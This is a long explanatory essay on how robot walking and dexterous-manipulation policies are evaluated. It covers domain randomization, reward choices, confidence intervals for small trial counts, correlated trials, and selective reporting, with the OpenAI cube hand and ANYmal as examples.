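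Afterwards the friction policy walked outdoors on concrete, asphalt, pebbles, grass and sand without falling. The researchers report no outdoor walks with the unrandomized policy, so it might have crossed the sand too. That policy had already coped with the facility's flat ground. The researchers don't describe the ground's material, but if it was loose, the unrandomized policy had handled a surface missing from its simulator.

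### Better in simulation, worse on the robot

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) kept the randomization the same and changed the reward and other parts of the training method. They also used a Go2, but with a laser scanner that gave the policy a map of the ground's height. All versions trained on the same simulated stairs, slopes and rough ground, with the same friction range and sensor noise. Kordos and colleagues trained 12 policies for most versions.

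The main version lost reward in proportion to the mechanical power of its joints:

$$r=r_{\text{track}}-\lambda\sum_j\lvert\tau_j\,\dot q_j\rvert$$

Here $r_{\text{track}}$ is the reward for following the commanded speed and direction, $\tau_j$ and $\dot q_j$ are the torque and speed of joint $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A second version, with no power penalty, reached harder terrain in simulation (an average level of 3.72 against 3.11) but used about four times as much energy per metre on flat ground.

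On the real robot the order was reversed. The researchers commanded 1 metre per second and counted any human intervention as a failure.

| Course | Without energy penalty | With energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Ramp up, then a 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 cm and 20 cm platforms, then a ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Kordos and colleagues think the gait is the likely reason. Without the penalty, the robot bounded, with all four feet off the ground 22% to 26% of the time. With it, the robot trotted and always kept at least one foot down. A bounding robot has to land at the right moment, and real motors and communication links add delays. The researchers tested this explanation in simulation by delaying commands by 20 milliseconds, a delay that training had not included. The typical speed error rose from 0.19 to 0.26 metres per second with the penalty,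 and from 0.17 to 0.47 without it.

Changing only the reward raised the success rate on the two obstacle courses from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10. But the bounding policy may have failed because training had not varied the delay. Spoljaric and colleagues, for example, randomized delays of up to 15 milliseconds. With such delays in training, the bounding policy might have learned to move carefully without the energy penalty, and the penalty might then have added little. Kordos and colleagues didn't test this. Their obstacles were also rigid ramps and platforms similar in shape to those in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trot would do better in mud.

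They also trained some versions to prefer a particular stepping pattern, by limiting how long each foot stays in the air and how many feet touch the ground at once. In simulation, these versions reached lower terrain levels than otherwise identical versions without the limits (3.33 versus 3.72 without the energy penalty, and 2.65 versus 3.11 with it). A prescribed gait can therefore make a robot less capable on rough ground. The ANYmal's pattern works differently, because its policy can correct the foot's path at every step, and Lee and colleagues did not test a version without the pattern.

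### Training without the teacher or the terrain schedule

Lee and colleagues tested the other ingredients of the ANYmal's controller by training several versions of it, five times each. In one version, they skipped the teacher and trained a network with 0.4 seconds of memory directly by reinforcement learning, using the teacher's reward and settings. This network could not walk on a slope or get over a step, and its short training episodes show that it never learned to balance. The same network learned these skills when it copied a teacher.

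After a milder change, the student imitated the teacher's commands but not its internal summary of the terrain. That student did about as well on slopes and against pushes but succeeded less often on steps.

A third test examined the adaptive terrain schedule. During training, the program measures how often the robot moves in the commanded direction faster than 0.2 metres per second. It looks for terrains where the robot does this 50% to 90% of the time, and keeps changing their dimensions slightly to find new ones as the robot improves. The researchers compared this with a teacher trained on terrains drawn at random from the same ranges. That teacher's success rates were significantly lower, its reward levelled off at a lower value, and its episodes were shorter. They explain that many randomly drawn terrains are too hard for a robot early in training, which soon falls and learns little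 from them.

Drawing terrains evenly from a range is the basic form of randomization, so this test shows that the order of practice can make policies trained on the same range better or worse. OpenAI's experiment with fixed ranges led to the same conclusion for a robot hand.

These tests all took place in simulation on rigid ground. They show that the teacher and the schedule helped the robot learn to walk over hills and steps, but not how much either contributed in snow.

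### Main cause or one ingredient

The case for randomization as the main cause rests on two results. In the robot hand experiments, broader randomization gave much better transfer for the same training time. In the slope test, a policy trained on varied bodies and floors fell less often than one trained without that variation, although neither had trained on slopes. Defenders can also argue that some rival causes are effects of randomization. For example, a policy that trains on slippery floors and under shifting loads gets more reward with a cautious gait, so if that gait helps a robot cross mud, randomization may still be responsible.

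The case against crediting randomization is that other ingredients, such as the energy penalty and the teacher, made large differences while the randomization stayed the same. The ANYmal's training also supports this case. Lee and colleagues list pushes, friction and sensor noise as the physical quantities they randomized, a much shorter list than OpenAI's. If robots needed broad randomization to withstand unsimulated conditions, the ANYmal would have been unlikely to succeed. Its varied terrain makes up some of the difference, but only if terrain counts as randomization.

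Both sides can be right if randomization is necessary for transfer but does nothing special for snow. A policy that can't stand on a laboratory floor can't cross a snowfield either, so removing randomization could ruin its performance in snow just because it ruins it everywhere. To separate the two effects, a researcher can compare the loss in the snow with the loss on the floor:

$$\text{specific benefit}=(S_{\text{rand}}-S_{\text{none}})_{\text{snow}}-(S_{\text{rand}}-S_{\text{none}})_{\text{floor}}$$

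In the moon facility, removing randomization made almost no difference to the success rate on flat ground but clearly lowered it on the slope, so randomization helped specifically on the slope. Akkaya and colleagues measured the gap between hand-set and automatic randomization ranges only on the ordinary hand, so the gap with a glove on could be larger, smaller or the same.

### Comparisons missing from these five studies

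Three of the five teams could have made the missing comparison with policies they already had. Naik and colleagues could have tested their unrandomized policy on the same sand and grass as the randomized one. Spoljaric and colleagues could have taken their fixed-stiffness policies outdoors, which would have shown whether adjustable stiffness explains the walks on mud. Kordos and colleagues could have run the bounding and trotting versions over foam or loose soil. Each test would have required robot time but no new training.

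For the hand, the most useful comparison would be to repeat the ten trials with the glove on, using both the hand-set block policy and the large ADR policy. But the hand-set policy averaged only 2.7 targets without a glove, so its score could not drop much. A fairer test would use a hand-set policy retuned to match ADR's performance without the glove.

Testing randomization's effect on the ANYmal would require training new controllers. Lee and colleagues did not train a version without randomized friction and pushes. They did train a teacher on uniformly sampled terrains, but it can't run on a real robot because it depends on information only the simulator has. Someone would have to train one student from that teacher and another from a teacher trained without randomized physics, then test both in the same mud as the published controller.

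## Turning a handful of successes into a failure rate

All of these comparisons would end in a count, such as nine successful crossings out of ten. A reader usually wants to know how often the robot would succeed if it kept crossing for a month, and ten attempts give only a rough estimate of that.

### What two successes in ten can mean

Suppose every trial succeeds with the same unknown probability $p$, whatever happened in the trials before it. The exact interval, which the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, contains every value of $p$ that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or low. For $k$ successes in $n$ trials, its lower end $p_L$ and upper end $p_U$ solve

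$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The best Rubik's cube policy completed the full scramble in two out of ten trials. If its true success rate were 2.5%, it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding two or more times in ten trials. If its true rate were 55.6%, it would have the same chance of succeeding two or fewer times. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 3% to 56%, so the hand might complete a scramble once in 40 attempts or more than half the time.

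When every trial succeeds, the first equation shrinks to $p_L^{\,n}=0.025$. Ten successes in ten give $0.025^{1/10}=0.69$, and five in five give $0.025^{1/5}=0.48$.

| Result | Count | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, full scramble | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | 6% to 51% |
| Robot hand, half the scramble | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| Robot hand, full scramble with cameras reading the face angles | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |
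| ANYmal at any step height without a failure | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| A1 on each type of foam | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| A1 stepping down 15 cm | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% | 38% to 96% |

The last column uses Wilson's method, a common approximation. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, lists Wilson intervals for every possible result of ten trials, so readers can look most of them up. If many teams computed exact intervals from independent trials, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Exact intervals are often wider than necessary to reach 95%. Wilson intervals are narrower, but for some values of $p$ they miss the true rate slightly more than 5% of the time.

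*Physical AI* recommends either method for rates near 0% or 100%, where the textbook formula (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is unreliable. After ten successes in ten trials, that formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty for ten trials at about ±30 points near a 50% rate and ±19 points near 90%, but the second range would extend to 109%. The exact interval for nine successes in ten is 55% to 99.7%.

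Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the policies is real. In the 2026 experiment by Kordos and colleagues, the Go2 completed the obstacle courses in nine of ten runs with the energy penalty and three of ten without it. The exact intervals, 55% to 99.7% and 7% to 65%, overlap. But if the penalty made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. OpenAI's two best cube policies completed one and two full scrambles, respectively, in ten trials each, which is almost no evidence that either is better.

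A small number of trials also limits what we can conclude from a baseline's failure. Kumar and colleagues stopped testing a method after two drastic failures, but a controller that fails both of its two trials could still have a success rate of up to 84%.

### When nothing went wrong

A perfect record sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If a robot fails with probability $q$ in each trial, the chance of no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the rule of three:

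$$q_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 crossings without a fall, the robot's true fall rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This approximation, three divided by the number of trials, is poor for very small samples. For five trials without a fall it gives 60%, but the exact figure is 45%.

The rule puts the whole 5% on one side, because with no failures the only question is how high the failure rate could be. The exact interval above puts 2.5% on each side, so for ten successes in ten trials its upper limit on the failure rate is 31%, compared with 26% with the whole 5% on one side. Limits from two reports are directly comparable only if both use the same convention.

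For a robot that walks for hours, time is a better measure of exposure than the number of trials. If failures arrive at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of none in $T$ hours as $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the same reasoning leads to

$$\lambda_U=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

The ANYmal's total walking time in the Subterranean Challenge is unclear. Lee and colleagues write that the controller drove "two ANYmal-B robots in four missions of 60 minutes", but they don't give walking times. If both robots walked throughout every mission, the total is eight robot-hours, and the failure rate could be as high as 0.37 an hour. If each mission used one robot, the total is four robot-hours, and the limit is 0.75 an hour. Eight hours is the maximum, because a robot that starts late or waits for its operator walks for less than the full hour,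 so 0.75 is the safer limit to quote.

At 0.75 failures an hour, a robot would complete only 47% of hour-long missions without failing. Four missions without a failure are impressive for a 2020 robot on a course its developers did not design, but a controller that fails in about half of such missions could also produce that result.

A humanoid study from the same period in the field's history is harder to convert. Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, walked a Digit robot over plazas, sidewalks, running tracks and grass. They report "one week of full-day testing" outdoors without a fall, but no walking hours or distance. A day of testing includes charging, moving the robot and deciding where to go next, so the exposure could be almost anything:

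| Assumed walking time | Highest fall rate compatible with no falls |
|---|---|
| 5 hours (one hour on each of five days) | 0.6 an hour |
| 20 hours (four hours on each of five days) | 0.15 an hour |
| 56 hours (eight hours on each of seven days) | 0.05 an hour |

The limit varies more than tenfold between the first and last rows. It also applies only to ground and treatment like that week's. The researchers mention elsewhere in the paper that a very strong pull on a cable can make the robot fall.

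A failure rate is much easier to estimate when a report states the exposure, as the newer *ReLoco* (2026) does. *ReLoco* describes a policy for the humanoid Tiangong 3.0 that completed about ten minutes of outdoor walking and running without a fall, under randomly chosen speed commands. That result is consistent with a rate of up to 18 falls an hour, or about one every three minutes. This sounds far worse than the week of testing in 2023, but only because *ReLoco* gives readers enough information to calculate a limit.

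The Poisson formula assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate varies at any real site. A robot that walks for 50 minutes along a corridor and 10 minutes on a staircase may face almost all of its risk of failure on the stairs. Its hourly failure rate then applies only to that mix, and would be too low for a building where the robot spends more of its time on stairs.

### Ten trials on one robot at one site

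All these calculations assume independent trials, but real trials share a robot, a site, a day and an operator. A weak motor affects all ten trials. The operator may steer around the same deep patch every time, and after three crossings the mud has a firm track. *Physical AI* lists shared setups, operators and continuous operation as sources of correlation between robot trials.

If a team runs all its trials at one site, its 95% interval can miss the average success rate across sites much more than 5% of the time. Suppose a policy crosses mud 95% of the time at half of all sites and 35% of the time at the other half, so its average rate is 65%. Each of many teams picks a site at random, runs ten trials there and computes an exact 95% interval. At the easy sites, 60% of the teams see ten successes and get an interval of 69% to 100%, which excludes the average. At the hard sites, 26% of the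 teams see two successes or fewer and get intervals that end below 65%. Overall, 43% of the intervals miss the average. If each team had instead run one trial at each of ten randomly chosen sites, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the average.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

$$D=1+(m-1)\,\rho,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials in each group that shares conditions, $\rho$ is the correlation between two trials in the same group, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent trials that would give the same information. In the mud example $\rho$ is about 0.40, so ten trials at one site give about as much information as two independent trials.

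Measured correlations can be higher still. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four policies that move objects between bins with a robot arm. Runs averaged about 4.4 placements, and completion times within a run had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71. The design effect is a little over 3, so the placements in a run carried about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. In the simulated benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), each job starts from the state the last one left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends counting runs as the unit or modelling the dependence between jobs, and warns that standard corrections are unreliable when there are few runs.

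A perfect record makes the problem harder to detect. A researcher can estimate $\rho$ only if some groups do better than others, and when nothing fails there is no difference to measure. Five successful crossings of one mattress don't show whether another mattress would have been harder.

### The same policy on a changed hand

OpenAI accidentally measured the effect of a changed setup. When Akkaya and colleagues reran their old block-turning policy on the modified hand, the average number of targets reached in a row fell from 18.8 to 4.0. They published every trial, so a reader can compare this drop with the chance variation between trials.

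In the original ten trials, the robot reached 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1 targets. The average is 18.8, with a standard error of 5.4 and a 95% interval from about 7 to 31. In the rerun it reached 17, 10, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the average of 4.0 lies outside that interval. If the setup had made no difference, two lists would differ this much in about 1% of cases, by a standard test that compares their ranks.

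Single trials still varied widely within one setup, with a standard deviation of 17 targets in the original batch, slightly more than the 14.8 by which the average fell. Averaging over ten trials removes most of that variation, but not a difference that affects all ten. With 1,000 trials on the original hand, the team would have known its average almost exactly but would have predicted the rerun no better.

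Between the two projects OpenAI also changed its simulator, and the same policy's average in simulation fell from 43.4 to 33.8 targets. With 500 simulated trials in each batch, that drop is about nine standard errors, too large to be due to chance.

Smaller changes can also matter. Between runs, Arkhangelskiy varied which side of the workspace held the external camera and which held the destination bin. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 had a completion rate of 57.8% with both on the same side and 35.6% with them on opposite sides. That 22-point difference exceeds the gap between the leading policies. This policy relies on camera images, so the result doesn't carry over to a robot that walks without vision, but a change an operator might never notice can evidently affect results by more than the difference a study sets out to measure.

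Training adds variation that no number of trials on one policy will show. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, a 2025 study from the Toyota Research Institute, expresses this as an average over the network weights $w$ that training might produce:

$$p(\text{success})=\int p_{\text{eval}}(\text{success}\mid w)\;p_{\text{train}}(w)\,dw$$

Its intervals cover the first factor but not the second, as the 2025 study acknowledges. A report that tests one trained policy therefore gives stronger evidence about that policy than about the method that produced it. Policies trained with the same method can perform very differently. Dai and colleagues trained three RMA policies whose success rates with a load had a standard deviation of 26 points.

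The unit to count also depends on the claim. A survey of robot hands, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), notes that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects, not the number of trials. Likewise, a claim that a policy withstands unsimulated conditions in general depends on the number of conditions. OpenAI showed five disturbances: the glove, the straps, the blanket, the pen and the giraffe. The team did not pick these at random, which is a separate problem. But even if it had drawn them at random from everything that might happen to a robot hand, and the hand had coped with all five, the share of disturbances it can cope with might be as low as 48%.

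### One set of trials, several success rates

The number of successes depends on where the researchers set the bar. The two batches of block trials show how strongly:

| Success means reaching at least | Original hand | Modified hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 target | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 targets | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 10 targets | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 25 targets | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The change of hardware barely affected the policy's performance by the most lenient standard, but by the strictest the policy stopped working. The gloved hand is said to have managed "multiple" turns and flips, with no count given, and that is close to the most lenient standard.

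In ten trials, the best cube policy completed half the scramble 60% of the time and all of it 20% of the time. If five steps counted as success, its rate would be 100%. Only the 20% measures how often it solved a thoroughly scrambled cube.

For a walking robot, the choice is usually between staying upright and getting somewhere. In their simulated comparison, Kumar and colleagues recorded both success and distance:

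| Method | Success rate | Distance covered (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust policy | 62.4% | 1.13 |
| System identification | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| RMA with the module switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 |

The robust policy has the highest success rate of the three weaker methods but covers the least ground, so their ranking depends on the measure used. Full RMA beat all three on both measures, so the main conclusion of that comparison holds.

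A time limit can also cause a test to count a slow success as a failure. In the step test, ANYmal had ten seconds to get its front and hind legs over the step. At a commanded speed of 0.2 m/s, the older controller covers at most two metres in that time, including the approach. Lee and colleagues also ran it at 0.6 m/s, so slowness alone is less likely to explain its failures.

Reports also need a rule for counting human help. Kordos and colleagues counted any intervention as a failure, while the ANYmal's forest averages left out the older controller's falls. Hardware shutdowns need a similar rule, as ReLoco's tests of falling and getting up show. Of 47 attempts, 34 led to falls after which the policy was still running, five produced no fall, and in eight the robot's hardware protection shut it down immediately. If the robot had got up after all 34 falls, its recovery rate would be 100% with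 the eight shutdowns excluded and 81% (34 of 42) with them included.

Partial credit makes an average success rate ambiguous. Radosavovic and colleagues compared their 2023 policy with Agility Robotics' own controller in the company's simulator, using ten runs per terrain, and gave partial credit when the robot crossed only part of the terrain. An average of 50% could then mean that the robot fell halfway across in every run or that it crossed completely in half of them, a difference that matters to anyone who has to retrieve the robot.

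Even careful measures can give different rankings of the same policies. In Arkhangelskiy's data, GR00T finished the largest share of placements within 30 seconds, at 51%, compared with 47% for OpenPI and 44% for a third policy, ACT. OpenPI was fastest relative to a human operator, averaged over the four types of object, and ACT beat the human's time most often. He recommends one of these measures as a default, but his data support the more basic precaution of choosing the measure before seeing the results.

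### How many trials teams usually run

Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 on policies that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. He works for Positronic Robotics, which publishes a rival way of evaluating policies, so he has an interest in finding fault with current practice. But others report similar problems. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) says that evaluations of robot manipulation often stop at 10 to 60 trials and often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. The Toyota researchers warned of a risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

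These figures come from robot arms and hands, but the walking tests discussed here are no larger. Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran five trials per task, Kordos and colleagues (2026) ran five per course, and Naik and colleagues (2026) ran ten per policy.

The Toyota study is the exception in Arkhangelskiy's survey, with 50 real trials for each task, policy and condition, and displays that helped the operators reproduce the starting positions. Even so, it warns that it may have missed small effects. If a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 independent trials, the exact 95% interval for its success rate is 36% to 64%. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials per task for finer comparisons, which narrows the uncertainty to about ±10 points at a rate of 50%. Arkhangelskiy estimates that ±5 points takes about 380 trials, using a success rate of 70% as his example, but his formula gives about 320 at that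 rate and 380 at 50%.

Few laboratories will test a robot in a bog 380 times, and they don't always need to, because recording how far each trial got gives more information than recording only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which graded scores established a difference in 18 trials that would have taken 80 trials scored as success or failure. Arkhangelskiy's own test compares the full spread of completion times. With 25 to 30 runs per object, it reliably separated two of his three closest pairs of policies, while comparing the share of runs finished within 30 or 60 seconds separated none.

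Better scores don't make dependent trials independent, though, and they don't help a reader who lacks the basic numbers. *Physical AI* summarizes an earlier critique of robot evaluations, which found inadequate reporting of trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria, uncertainty and types of failure.

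## Estimating what was tried and not shown

A confidence interval accounts for luck in the attempts a team counted, but not for attempts it left out. Selective reporting means showing some attempts, conditions or policies and leaving out others, depending on how they turned out. A robot that falls in most of its crossings can still have a flawless published record if the team keeps filming until one succeeds and shows only that one. Teams choose which clips go into a short video, and few choose one in which the robot falls.

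### Five successes out of five, or out of twenty

A robot hand could be running either a strong policy, which copes with 80% of the disturbances somebody might think of, or a weak one, which copes with 25%. A viewer watches a video of the hand coping with five different disturbances and wants to know which policy was running.

If the team chose the five disturbances in advance and showed every result, the chance of five successes is

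$$\text{strong: }0.8^5=0.328,\qquad \text{weak: }0.25^5=0.00098$$

The first number is about 336 times the second. This factor, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the viewer's earlier odds. A viewer who had thought both policies equally likely should now be 99.7% sure that the strong one was running.

Now suppose the team tried 20 disturbances and released five clips, all of them successes. It could do this whenever at least five of the 20 worked. For a policy that copes with a share $p$ of disturbances, the chance of that is

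$$P(\text{at least 5 of 20})=1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{20}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{20-k}$$

With $p=0.25$, the chances of exactly 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 successes are 0.3%, 2.1%, 6.7%, 13.4% and 19.0%. They add up to 41.5%, so the weak policy yields enough clips (five or more) 58.5% of the time. The strong policy practically always does. Enough clips are therefore $1/0.585\approx1.7$ times as likely under the strong policy, and a viewer who started at even odds should be only 63% sure that the strong policy was running.

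| Disturbances tried | Strong policy yields five clips | Weak policy yields five clips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 336 |
| 8 | 94.4% | 2.7% | 35 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 7.8% | 13 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 58.5% | 1.7 |
| 40 | almost 100% | 98.4% | 1.02 |

A viewer seldom knows which row applies, and even a small chance of selection greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the viewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the team tried five disturbances and showed them all, and a 10% chance that it tried 20 and picked five successes to show. The strong policy then produces the video with probability $0.9\times0.328+0.1\times1=0.395$ and the weak one with probability $0.9\times0.00098+0.1\times0.585=0.059$. The ratio of the two is less than 7, compared with 336 if the viewer were certain that the team showed everything it tried.

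The figure of 1.7 holds only if the viewer doesn't know how many of the 20 worked. If the team showed the same five clips but also reported that exactly five worked, the evidence would favour the weak policy by about 1.2 million to 1, because a policy that copes with 80% of disturbances almost never fails 15 times in 20.

### Where the picking happens

**Conditions.** People who play with a robot before filming it soon learn what it survives, and they may then film only that. The wording of a report is often the best clue to what else they tried. Akkaya and colleagues introduce the glove, straps, blanket, pen and giraffe with "for example" and call their pictures "examples of perturbations we tried", so they may have tried others. In their October 2019 blog post announcing the result, they wrote that the hand coped "under all tested perturbations". Taken literally, that means no disturbance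 they tried defeated the hand, which would put the result in the top row of the table. But without a full list, a reader can't tell whether "all tested" includes informal attempts. A reader should look for a complete list, at least one condition in which the robot failed, and conditions chosen by somebody outside the team.

A team is also likely to have left fewer attempts out of its report if each one was hard to repeat. The robot hand needs only seconds for a turn or flip, so a team could film many short takes with a toy giraffe in an afternoon. In the Subterranean Challenge, the organizers set the missions, and a team could not quietly repeat one that went badly.

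Teams usually train several policies and save copies, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose ten checkpoints each succeed in 50% of trials, and a team tests each one ten times on the real robot and publishes only the best result. On average, that result is 7.4 successes out of ten, and 43% of the time it is eight or more. Ten new trials with the chosen checkpoint would average five successes. So it matters how many policies and checkpoints the team ran on the robot, and whether the published trials took place before or after the choice.

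*NoTVLA* (2025), a paper on a system for robots that handle objects, acknowledges this limit. It describes its results as estimates for a single checkpoint and treats the 20 real-robot trials per task as a sanity check rather than its main evidence. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a less careful case, The Colosseum, a benchmark with hundreds of test sets for which each competing method was trained only once. Those results can't show whether a method is good or its training run was lucky.

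OpenAI ran four policies on the Rubik's cube and published all ten trials for each, including the two policies that never got halfway through the task. The team appears to have used the best of the four for the tests with the glove and other disturbances. That is a sensible way to show what the method can do, but nobody knows whether the other three policies would have worked with the glove.

**Takes.** If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ in each attempt, the chance of at least one good take in $m$ attempts is

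$$1-(1-p)^m$$

A policy with a 30% success rate has an 83% chance of producing at least one good take in five attempts, since $1-0.7^5=0.83$. If the team needs a good take for each of five disturbances, it has a 40% chance of getting all five with five attempts at each, and about a 1 in 400 chance with one attempt at each.

Choosing which takes to show has a larger effect when a team also chooses which conditions to show. If a policy fails 90% of the time under every disturbance, a team that tries 20 disturbances and films five takes of each has a 96% chance of recording at least one success for five or more disturbances. Five successful clips are therefore weak evidence by themselves, though nobody has accused the teams behind the well-known reports of working like this.

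If a team stops testing once the tally looks good, the success rate comes out too high, even when the team reports every attempt up to that point. Stopping early can be legitimate, though. *Physical AI* describes a statistical test for comparing two policies that lets researchers stop anywhere between 10 and 50 trials without raising the error rate, and that saves up to 32% of the trials. A reader should look for a test of this kind or a number of trials fixed beforehand.

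Editing a video clip can hide a fall, a rescue or a long pause. A clip is better evidence if it starts before the disturbance, runs at normal speed, and continues until the robot has finished or failed. OpenAI released a full solve of the cube and stated that it played in real time without edits. An uncut video rules out splicing but not earlier failed attempts. Those hardly matter here, because OpenAI also published the success rate. A hand that solves the cube 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so one filmed solve is unsurprising. The video of the glove and the giraffe comes with no such rate.

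Lee and colleagues released footage of the ANYmal's older controller falling in the forest. Such footage makes a comparison look lopsided if the team leaves out the new controller's falls, so it matters that they also wrote that the new controller never failed there. That statement covers the forest comparison, but not every walk the team took with the robot.

Selection also occurs across teams, when those with poor results don't write papers. Suppose 20 groups each test a new training method against an old one, with ten trials for each, and both methods have a true success rate of 50%. About 13% of the groups, or two or three of them, will find the new method ahead by 30 points or more. If only those groups write papers, readers will see two or three independent teams reporting a large gain and won't see the other groups' results.

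There is some evidence that published gains in robot learning are often fragile. *Physical AI* cites an audit of results on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, which found that many claimed improvements were not statistically significant. For walking robots, a reader can check how an older controller performed as a baseline in later papers by competing groups. Those groups have a reason to publish its failures, but also to take less care with it than with their own controllers.

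The clips that reach most people are the most entertaining ones. OpenAI posted on Twitter that its system could handle unexpected situations "such as being prodded by a stuffed giraffe". In the newsletter Normcore Tech, a technology writer admitted to retweeting that post after "a two-second glance", and mentioned its "fun visual prop". Computer Weekly named an article after the toy, *Plush giraffe perturbation*. Yet the poke is the disturbance closest to the training, and the blanket would have been better evidence, though it is less entertaining to look at.

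### One result in several wordings

Akkaya and colleagues describe the disturbed hand in three ways. Under the pictures, they write that the policy "is robust to all of them". In the main text, they claim only "multiple" rotations and flips. In the blog post, they say that the robot could perform "most flips and face rotations", "though not at peak performance". The blog post's claim is stronger than the main text's, since "most" implies more than half. There they also admit that the disturbances made the hand perform worse, which a reader would not guess from "robust to all of them".

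The journalists went further. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* said the hand "successfully solved the cube" under conditions it hadn't trained on, including the glove, the bound fingers and the giraffe. Futurism's *Watch a Robot Hand Solve a Rubik's Cube* reported that it could solve a cube "more often than not", even when the researchers interfered. That phrase probably comes from the 60% success rate, which OpenAI measured on the easier scramble without interference. BBC News' *Robot hand solves Rubik's cube, but not the grand challenge* was the most careful account.

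| Where | What the hand did when disturbed |
|---|---|
| Main text (Akkaya and colleagues) | "Multiple" rotations and flips, not quantified |
| Picture caption (Akkaya and colleagues) | "Robust to all of them" |
| Blog post (Akkaya and colleagues) | "Most" flips and rotations, below peak performance |
| BBC News | Disturbances did not necessarily prevent completion; no 100% record |
| Computer Weekly | Cracked the cube while a toy giraffe nuzzled it |
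| MIT Technology Review | Solved the cube with the glove, bound fingers and giraffe |
| Futurism | Solved the cube more often than not |

A robot hand can complete most steps and still rarely solve the cube. A full scramble takes 43 steps. If every step has the same chance of success, a hand that finishes 20% of scrambles must succeed in about 96% of its steps, because $0.963^{43}\approx0.20$. Suppose a glove lowers that to 90%, which is still most steps. The hand would then finish a full scramble about 1% of the time, and half a scramble about 10% of the time. The hand may have solved a cube with the glove on, as MIT Technology Review reported, but OpenAI didn't report this in its published account.

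The BBC, citing OpenAI's researchers, reported that the hand "did not have a 100% record". This may refer to the attempts in which the hand was disturbed or to its performance in general. If it refers to the disturbed attempts, some of them failed and the video shows only a selection. This is normal for a demonstration, but viewers can't tell from the video alone.

By contrast, the description of the ANYmal's controller became more modest before publication. In the accepted manuscript, Lee and colleagues call the controller "radically robust" in both the abstract and the introduction. In the journal's published abstract, the word is "robust". The experiments are the same, and nobody outside the process knows whether an editor, a reviewer or the researchers removed the adverb. The manuscript also describes the controller as "reliably" trotting through mud, sand and snow, which is a claim about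 its success rate, but the researchers did not publish the number of runs. A reader who sees such a word can look for the count that would justify it.

### The argument over the cube

Most of the public criticism of OpenAI in October 2019 concerned the word "solving", because the policy only carried out moves that puzzle software had chosen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the blog post misleading and posted a list comparing what OpenAI had implied with what it had done. Design News' *Rubik's Cube-Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* reported that his chief complaint was the puzzle software. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* collected the replies. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was "surprised and saddened" by criticism he considered bad faith, and Marcus answered that he was stating facts. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning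 researcher at Carnegie Mellon, called the research interesting and said he liked demos in general, but he disliked the habit of announcing research through "weapons-grade press releases".

Several news outlets published articles on the day of the announcement. In *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, Liang and Kurenkov attribute this to OpenAI's tendency to share its work with journalists before sharing it with most other researchers. The first readers therefore got the story before most specialists could read the paper and notice that nobody had counted the glove trials.

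Some specialists did comment that day. Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley told the BBC that the randomization method was genuine progress but that the demonstration was also "showmanship". Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan told MIT Technology Review that the cube and the earlier block were isolated tasks that each needed a great deal of engineering. OpenAI's Marcin Andrychowicz told the magazine that he expected the same approach to work for other objects. They disagreed about how far the method would carry over, and the video of the giraffe did not help settle that question.

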